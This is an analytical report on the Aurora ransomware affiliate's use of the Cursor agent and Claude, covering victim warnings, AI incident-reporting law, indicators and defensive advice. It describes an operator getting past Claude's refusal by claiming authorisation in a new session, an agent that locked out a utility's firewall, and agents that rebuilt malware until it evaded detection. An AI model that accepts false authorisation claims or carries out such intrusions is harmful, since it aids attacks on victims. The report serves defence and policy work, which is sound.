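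These warnings did not go to the four organisations that Aurora had already named on its leak site. Those organisations presumably knew they had been attacked, but a company can't learn from a listing which of its accounts the hackers control. CloudSEK could not identify a handful of the other victims. The most recent access on the server was to one of these unidentified victims, so an organisation that still had time to act may never have received a warning.

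Coverage of Gambit's report does not mention Gambit notifying victims, the police, Cursor or Anthropic. None of the six companies that Reuters identified responded to its request for comment. Some of them may have first learned from that request that an AI agent played a part in the attack.

According to the Reuters text in Claims Journal, the chat data was still online in July. The same directory contained stolen login material that another criminal could have copied. Asking the hosting company to take the server down would have protected the victims from this, but it would also have alerted the hacker and ended the researchers' access to the server. No source reports whether anyone asked the company to do so.

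Sophos faced a similar choice in June over the malware lab that may have belonged to Aurora's group. Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, told Help Net Security that the company was withholding the group's name because of active investigations, although the group was attacking organisations worldwide. A company could not have learned from the name alone that it was a victim, so withholding it probably did little harm.

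### Putting the records together

The victims, the security firms and the AI companies each had a different part of the evidence. For example, a manufacturer that found an unexplained login to its network from a rented server could learn little from the server's address alone. The security firms had the attacker's files, which could show that Aurora's affiliate had rented that server and what the affiliate had taken. Cursor could then look for the affiliate's account and for other companies the affiliate had attacked.

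Anthropic's most useful contribution would have been the text of any conversations it had kept after its classifiers flagged them. Such text can be enough to identify a victim, as it was for Reuters, and Anthropic could have warned any victim it identified without knowing who the hacker was.

The victims' records would help show how much damage the agent's work did, which is unclear from the chats. For example, the agent might report that it had found a working password, but only the victim's logs would show whether anyone then used it to copy files.

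Contacting the target would also have settled whether the work was authorised. Cursor's or Anthropic's staff could have asked the company's head of security whether it had hired someone to test its network. They would have had to ask someone who would know, because companies often keep such tests secret from most of their staff. A real tester might object to an AI company contacting a client, but that seems a minor drawback when the account had already raised several alarms.

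However, companies may not trust an unexpected warning about a break-in from an AI company, because it could look like a trick. UltraViolet Cyber's *Threat Advisory* (2026) listed calls from people posing as the IT help desk among the ways Aurora's hackers get in, and advised companies to verify such calls by calling back. A warning from a national CERT is easier to verify, and a CERT is more likely to know whom to call.

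### The published indicators

Both security firms published indicators of compromise. CloudSEK's list includes eight server addresses, the address of Aurora's negotiation site, the file name of the ransom note, and fingerprints of the Windows and Linux versions of the encrypting software. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents, which defenders can use to recognise exact copies of the file.

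Gurucul's *Aurora ransomware targets ESXi, abuses Cursor Agent for exploitation* (2026) repeated indicators from Gambit's report a day after that report came out, including 21 server addresses. These include six of the eight addresses CloudSEK listed, and the fingerprint of the ransomware's Linux version matches CloudSEK's. The overlap supports Markovic's remark that Gambit and CloudSEK had apparently worked from the same directory. A defender who used only one of the lists would still miss some addresses.

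Defenders can search their old network logs for these addresses. A connection between April and July would be a strong reason to investigate, but a more recent one might be harmless, because hosting companies rent the same address to new customers. Defenders can also block the addresses and search their computers for the encrypting software. But Aurora can rent new servers and rebuild its software, which changes the software's fingerprint. By the time defenders find a matching ransom note, it is usually too late to prevent the damage.

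Rules that detect behaviour are harder to evade. CloudSEK published one that detects the unusual way Aurora displays its ransom note on some servers, and expected it to cause few false alarms. By 1 September, SOC Prime (2026), which sells detection rules, had rules for other behaviour, such as commands that shut down virtual machines one after another. Attackers take some of these steps shortly before encryption, so a defender would have to react fast.

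One of the five ready-made search queries that Gurucul offered with its list misspells the name of the ransom note, so it would not find the file. A defender who ran that query and saw no results might wrongly conclude that the network was clean.

Indicators also help identify an attacker during an incident. Black Hills Information Security came across CYFIRMA's description of Aurora while responding to a break-in, and recognised the group from the wording of the ransom note and the way the software had encrypted the files. It also cited a public tracker showing that victims appeared on Aurora's site an average of about 12 days after the break-in, which gave the response team a rough idea of how long it had before the victim might be listed.

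A victim could not tell from these indicators that the hacker had used Cursor, but the indicators could still help Cursor. CloudSEK marked four of the listed addresses as the affiliate's own servers, and it had found the Cursor logs on the affiliate's Linux machine. If Cursor ran on one of those servers without a VPN, the server's address should be in Cursor's login records. Cursor could have searched those records for the four addresses on the day the list came out.

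### Notices in Anthropic's own investigations

In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate". That wording does not make clear how many targets Anthropic notified, or whether it notified those the attackers failed to breach.

In the introduction to its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic mentioned sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners, but not warning victims. Authorities may pass a warning on to victims, but that takes time.

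A full warning might have to reach those whose data was stolen as well as the company that was hacked. According to the same report, one group of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. If only the provider had been warned, those customers would have depended on it to tell them. A similar problem could arise with Aurora's victims, which included companies that hold other people's records, such as a title insurer.

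### What the law required

Several laws require companies to report AI incidents or stolen data. They differ in who must report and how serious the harm must be.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident", explained below | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
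| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident", explained below | Usually 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 33 | The organisation that controls the personal data | A security breach affecting personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
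| Louisiana's breach notification law | Businesses that own or license the data | Theft of unencrypted personal information, such as names with Social Security numbers | 60 days after discovery, to the people affected |

SB 53 almost certainly did not apply. The four kinds of critical safety incident it defines include the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, but in the Aurora case the hackers deceived the model.

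The fourth is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It applies only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In a cyberattack, the model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but Aurora's hackers chose the targets and steered the agent. The full cost to the victims is unknown, but the ransom wallet that CloudSEK examined held 7 bitcoin, far less than $1 billion.

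The EU definition of a serious incident is much broader. It includes an incident that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Three of the six companies Reuters identified are in Belgium, Germany and Italy.

Article 73 is still a poor fit for Cursor. It covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or policing, and the Act does not list general code editors among them. The Act also set August 2026 as the earliest date this reporting duty could begin, which was after the last recovered chat.

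Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to report the case. It has applied to the makers of the most capable models since August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 very probably passes its threshold for training compute. Anthropic has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets out how such companies can comply. Under the code, a company makes a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks, and within 15 days for serious harm to property. If the case falls into both categories and Anthropic first learned of it from Reuters on 27 August, the deadlines were 1 and 11 September.

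Anthropic could argue that nobody has shown how much its model contributed to any one break-in. That argument is weaker under the code, which also covers cases where a company suspects a causal link with reasonable likelihood. Anthropic would have a better case arguing that the incident was not "serious", since neither the Act nor the code defines that word by an amount of money or a number of victims. The code may also be aimed mainly at attacks on the AI companies themselves, since its example of a breach is the theft of model weights.

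Anthropic had an arguable but not a clear duty to report. It may have done so without the public knowing, because these reports go to the EU's AI Office. The same applies to xAI, which signed the code's safety chapter and whose models Sophos found in the attacks. Whether Cursor's own model, Composer, falls under Article 55 depends on how much computing power went into training it.

Breach notification law requires the victims of an attack to tell the people whose data was exposed. Stolen passwords and documents may have passed through Cursor's and Anthropic's systems, but the security failure was on the victims' networks. DeXpose reported that the Bayou Title breach exposed Social Security numbers. If it did, and if Bayou Title discovered the breach when Aurora listed the company on 29 April, Louisiana law gave the company until 28 June to tell the people affected. None of the reports on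 Aurora mentions whether it did so.

Those deadlines start when a company learns of the breach, not when the hacker gets in. A company that doesn't know about a break-in can't report it, and the people whose data the hackers took don't find out either. A warning from Cursor or Anthropic could therefore have triggered a hacked company's legal duty to tell those people, even if neither AI company had such a duty itself.

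SpaceX is also a listed company, and US stock market rules require listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule probably did not apply to Aurora's use of Cursor. An incident "on or conducted through" a company's own systems counts only if it endangers those systems or the information in them, and Aurora's hackers endangered other companies' systems.

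### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary agreement, with nine other companies and six countries (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines for doing so. The agreement came more than two months after the Reuters story. Had it been in place earlier, it would have helped Aurora's victims only if the alerts had reached them or somebody able to warn them.

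### The incident databases

Two public databases list the case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1661* (2026) dates the incident to 8 April, the date of the first recovered chat. It names Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers of the AI, and Christeyns, Teckentrup, the Helideck Certification Agency and Bayou Title among those allegedly harmed. An editor, Daniel Atherton, compiled the entry from the published reports. The entry is mostly careful, using "reportedly" and "alleged" where they are needed, but it wrongly lists Aurora's ransomware as an AI system.

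The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents. An AI system wrote the summary and classification in the monitor's entry, *Hackers Exploit SpaceX's Cursor AI to Breach Seven Companies*. The entry attributes ransomware infections and extortion attempts directly to the use of Cursor, which the Reuters story did not do. The monitor carries a disclaimer that its information should not be treated as the official view of the OECD or its members.

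Both entries make the case easier to find and count, but they rest on the same few published reports. Neither entry is based on original investigation of the attacks or on records obtained directly from Cursor or Anthropic, so the two listings do not independently confirm that either company was at fault.

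## What security experts said about coding agents

Most of the expert comment on the Aurora case comes from the firms that investigated it or from other security vendors. Curtis Simpson and Eyal Sela, who told Reuters what they thought of the coding agent, both work for Gambit. When Gambit Security (2026) announced $61 million in funding in February, it promoted its product alongside its research on a lone attacker who used AI against nine Mexican government institutions.

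Gambit stands to sell more when companies fear such attacks, but it also reported that the agent failed many times and warned that the agent's role in each break-in is uncertain. Those admissions make the firm more believable, though its larger claims still need checking against other evidence.

Anthropic has mixed interests. Accounts of Claude's part in serious crimes hurt its reputation, but they also advertise how capable its models are.

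Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, is more independent of these companies. His article *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) discusses how extortion groups use AI. He published it six weeks before the Aurora reports came out, so he does not assess that case.

### Simpson's forecast

Simpson expects the contest between attackers and safeguards to be endless. He also called AI-assisted hacking the new normal. "We'll see more and more of this all the time," he said in a Reuters article carried by Claims Journal.

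Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts supports him on the direction of change, with criminals moving from using Claude to prepare attacks to using it to carry them out. Guru and colleagues found that use of Claude to look up accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% between the first and second halves of the year they studied, and use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Use for developing malware and other capabilities fell by 12%, and use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

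"New normal" is too strong for the period the study covered, because hands-on work inside victims' networks was still rare among the accounts. The study ended in March 2026, just before the first recovered Aurora chat.

Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* described a second Gambit investigation from August, into a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code during intrusions into six organisations in late June. Gambit linked this person, with medium confidence, to a different ransomware operation called The Gentlemen.

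The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer version than the one Aurora used. In one intrusion it identified the target as a live system that the operator had no confirmed permission to test, and refused to continue. The operator started a new session, claimed to have authorisation and repeated the request, and Claude complied. The same method had worked for Aurora on the older model.

Simpson's forecast of an endless contest is hard to disprove, so it is more useful to estimate how long each refusal delays an attacker. Aurora's hackers met only a handful of refusals. If there were five and each delayed them by ten minutes, the safeguards took less than an hour from them in six weeks. The real-time blocks on Anthropic's newer models should delay attackers more, although some will switch to a model without safeguards, as one person in the Talos logs did. Simpson could be right that the contest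 will last, even if it becomes much harder for the attackers.

### How much faster the agent made the hackers

Sela estimated that the agent probably made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster" because it let them skip work they would otherwise have done by hand. This figure is an expert's impression, not a measurement, and it is ambiguous.

Suppose a task takes a hacker ten hours without the agent. If speed rises by 30 to 50%, the hacker gets through 1.3 to 1.5 times as much work in an hour, and the task takes

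10 / 1.3 ≈ 7.7 hours to 10 / 1.5 ≈ 6.7 hours

If the agent instead saves 30 to 50% of the time, the task takes

10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7 hours to 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 hours

The first reading is closer to Sela's words, but people often say "50% faster" when they mean "in half the time". Across both readings, the saving ranges from 2.3 to 5 hours.

Sela's published remark also leaves open whether the estimate covers a whole attack or only the tasks the hackers gave to the agent. The difference is large, because people carried out some stages themselves, including the release of the ransomware. Let *p* be the share of the original working time that goes on tasks the agent helps with, and let *s* be how many times faster it makes them. The whole attack then becomes faster by a factor of

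1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If those tasks take up 40% of the time in an attack and the agent makes them 50% faster, the whole attack becomes only about 15% faster. To make the whole attack 50% faster, the agent would have to make those tasks six times as fast. Nobody has published the actual percentage for Aurora.

Experts outside Gambit have been reluctant to give such numbers. In a blog post on how attackers and defenders use generative AI, Cisco Talos wrote that quantifying its effect on threats is "difficult at best", because most of the benefits can't be seen in the finished malware. The Aurora chats partly avoid this problem because they show the work in progress, but they don't show the same hacker doing the same work without the agent.

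CloudSEK saw Cursor in active use only in the final weeks of the server's timestamped record, so researchers might be able to compare how long the affiliate took to get from first access to control of a network before and after Cursor appears. They would have to allow for differences between the victims' networks and for the affiliate's growing experience, and with about twenty victims the result would be imprecise. It would still be better evidence than an impression. CloudSEK's report does not include this comparison.

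### Failed commands

Gambit, whose researchers Infosecurity Magazine quoted directly, found that most of the agent's commands failed at first. Some accounts credit CloudSEK with this finding, but CloudSEK's report does not contain it. CloudSEK recorded other kinds of failure. A fault in the affiliate's own network settings blocked one attack, and an attempt on a company that another ransomware group had breached about a year earlier failed completely, but CloudSEK did not attribute either failure to AI.

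Accounts of Gambit's findings also differ on who fixed the failed commands. According to *Hackers Used AI Assistant Cursor for Attacks on Corporate Networks*, the agent adjusted them itself or proposed alternatives. eSecurity Planet wrote that the hackers refined their instructions until some of the operations worked. Both probably happened, but rewriting instructions slows hackers down more than letting the agent make the corrections, and uses up the time the agent was supposed to save.

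A coding agent that fails often can still be faster than a person because it can retry so quickly. If attempts are independent, the average time to succeed is the time per attempt divided by the chance of success. For example, an agent that needs one minute per attempt and succeeds one time in five would take five minutes on average, while a person who needs fifteen minutes per attempt and succeeds two times in three would take 22.5 minutes.

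AI agents can sometimes recover from errors within seconds. The Cloud Security Alliance summarised an analysis by the security firm Sysdig of JadePuffer, a ransomware operation run largely by an AI agent. When an administrator login failed, the agent worked out why, fixed the problem and tried again within 31 seconds.

But retrying does not help with a task that the agent can never complete. In some of the Aurora sessions, the hackers got only a report of what the agent had tried, and they had to read it and decide what to do next. A fair estimate of the agent's benefit would subtract the time this took, but Sela did not explain whether the 30 to 50% figure accounts for it.

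Mistakes can also expose the attacker. In the June intrusions that Help Net Security described, Claude tried to change the firewall settings of an Australian energy utility. When its first attempts failed, it downloaded the firewall's full configuration, edited it and uploaded the new version, after which nobody could reach the firewall. An outage like that is likely to draw the victim's engineers to the device the attacker was tampering with. In other networks, the agent left descriptions of its reconnaissance and labels that could reveal the attack.

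### An experienced hand

Aurora's hackers seem to have known about this danger, since they forbade the agent from taking some of the riskiest actions. A novice might not have known which actions to forbid.

CloudSEK found other signs of an experienced person. The affiliate kept a private collection of self-written attack modules, documented in Russian, and had rebuilt one public toolkit into a separate program. Three months of target lists contained no addresses in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Russian-speaking criminals commonly avoid targets there, and somebody had to apply that rule consistently. CloudSEK described the affiliate as methodical and increasingly reliant on AI to plan each new attack.

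Sophos likewise found human review at work in the malware lab where a criminal used Cursor.

The chats alone would have shown much less about the affiliate's experience, since an expert in a hurry or a beginner could have typed "Find any working passwords." The evidence of that experience comes mainly from the other files on the server, which Cursor and Anthropic could not see.

### Does skill still matter?

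Anthropic wrote in September that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". A month earlier, Cisco Talos concluded that attackers' skill largely determines how much AI helps them. Both can be true, because Anthropic was describing what investigators can infer from an attack, while Talos was comparing what different attackers achieve with similar tools.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two fit together. Suppose there are 10 state-backed groups and 1,000 criminals. Before AI, 8 of the groups and 2 of the criminals can run a sophisticated operation, so an investigator who blames a state for one is right 80% of the time. With AI, 9 of the groups and the 50 most skilled criminals can run one. The same guess is now right only about 15% of the time (9 out of 59), even though these operations still take skill.

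Anthropic made a bolder claim in a heading: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". This does conflict with what Talos said, and Anthropic's own cases only partly support it.

One of the cases involved a Chinese-speaking group that ran automated searches for unknown software flaws around the clock. CyberScoop attributed the operation to two undergraduates, but according to Anthropic they were only some of the operators. The students may have lacked the resources of a state agency, but they were not beginners. They were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking.

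The attacks by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group are better evidence for Anthropic's claim. The affiliates often gave the AI a general goal and left it to analyse networks they didn't understand. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. But the affiliates knew what stolen data was worth and how to extort its owners.

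Judging from Talos's logs, much of the disagreement seems to come from treating skill as one thing. The person behind the bulk email operation understood mail systems well but programming poorly. AI wrote most of the software, and Talos judged that it had greatly extended what this person could do. A French speaker who harvested stolen passwords was also better at running intrusions than at writing the code for them. That person's target list had 9,180 machines, and the recovered files contained information from 54.

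Complete beginners did worse. One asked the model to find every kind of serious flaw at once and told it to be creative. The beginner grew frustrated with the results but could not suggest where to look. By contrast, Talos found a framework of more than a dozen specialised agents that broke into organisations without human intervention.

This evidence suggests that AI replaces programming skill more easily than it replaces knowledge of how to run an attack, though it can supply some of that knowledge too. In Gambit's June case, the operator asked which of a victim's databases mattered most, and Claude ranked them and pointed to the live production database and the client documents.

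Guru and colleagues challenge Talos most directly. In their data, technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of an account's risk score, and they concluded that the people who gain most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled. They also saw more people of low and medium skill using Claude in live operations.

That weak correlation between skill and risk counts against Talos's findings less than it seems to. A beginner with alarming plans can get a high risk score and achieve little. The researchers also had to judge skill from activity that Claude had assisted, and if AI makes beginners' work look expert, the measured correlation will be weaker than the true one. Talos's own evidence is limited because it compared a small number of cases by judgement and published no common measure of success.

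Other security firms side with Anthropic. THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* (2026) reported that the security company Check Point had documented intrusions in which AI issued thousands of commands with minimal human direction. According to the article, this makes it easier for less skilled criminals to carry out attacks. However, such attacks may still need a skilled person to set them up.

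Uren also pointed to the skill of turning access into money. The hacker who breached the Mexican agencies and another in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies both hacked well but struggled to get paid. JadePuffer failed at a more basic level: it encrypted files without saving the keys, so paying could not have recovered them, and its ransom note listed an example payment address copied from Bitcoin's documentation.

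Established groups can put AI to better use. Uren described FulcrumSec, an extortion group that demanded $25 million from the drug maker Novo Nordisk and claimed to have used AI agents to analyse data stolen from the company. Uren concluded that technically minded criminals use AI to hack, while sophisticated ones use it to negotiate.

Aurora doesn't fully fit that division. It already had a leak site, a way to negotiate and a network for laundering payments, and the published evidence shows it using AI for the hacking. For such a group, getting into more companies faster can lead directly to more ransom demands. Sela's estimate applies to an experienced criminal with that kind of support, not to a beginner working alone.

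### Advice to companies

Companies have received advice on two different risks, the coding agents their own staff use and the agents that attackers bring with them.

eSecurity Planet addressed the first. It advised companies to limit what their agents can reach, monitor what they do, and treat login details and programmers' machines as possible routes into the network. A coding agent that can run commands should therefore count as privileged software, the class of programs whose rights could do serious damage in the wrong hands. An agent that fixes a website's code, for example, has no need for the password to the payroll database.

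Monitoring an agent requires logs of what it did, such as the prompt histories that Cisco Talos studied. Companies should keep these logs where an intruder can't easily alter them. They should also restrict who can read the logs, which can contain passwords. In the logs Talos studied, for example, one person gave the model login details for servers.

These precautions would not have stopped Aurora, whose affiliate ran Cursor on a machine separate from the victims' computers. They do protect against other attacks that are already common. According to Gambit's second investigation, one operation collected 2,975 working keys and credentials, including keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's services, from 1,742 exposed machines between 5 April and 23 May 2026. Anthropic advises companies to guard their AI keys and the software connected to them as carefully as the credentials for their main systems.

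Against an attacker's own agent, the useful advice is mostly older than AI. CloudSEK's recommendations for Aurora include these:

- Retire or isolate computers whose operating systems no longer receive updates, because the affiliate repeatedly looked for them.
- Put backup systems on a separate part of the network with their own passwords. An intruder who controls the backups may be about to encrypt everything else.
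- Use long passwords for the accounts that run automated services, and remove unnecessary rights from them.
- Treat passwords saved in browsers as a target, and watch for programs that read them in bulk.
- After a suspected takeover of the whole network, change the password of the account that signs its login tickets twice, with a pause in between, so that forged tickets stop working.

CloudSEK sells security services, but most of these steps are settings changes and routine maintenance that a company could do without buying anything new. Talos's main recommendation has more commercial appeal for its owner, Cisco. Talos urged companies to use their own AI agents to sort through the growing number of alerts, so that human analysts can concentrate on the most important ones.

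eSecurity Planet argued that access rights, login details, the separation of networks and monitoring still determine how much damage an attacker can do, with or without AI. Defenders could also look for signs of AI itself. JadePuffer's agent left a running commentary that human attackers rarely write, and such traces can help investigators understand what happened. But an attacker can tell an agent to leave out the comments and labels, and an intruder who works by hand leaves none.

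With or without AI, an intruder who wants control of a network usually has to find out which accounts exist, collect passwords and use a stolen account to log in to machines it has never used before. A company can set alerts for those actions without knowing whether AI is involved.

Automation also weakens defences that recognise known malicious files. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Blocking one version would only have led the agents to change it again. But the new version would still have had to steal passwords or send data out of the network, which defenders could watch for.
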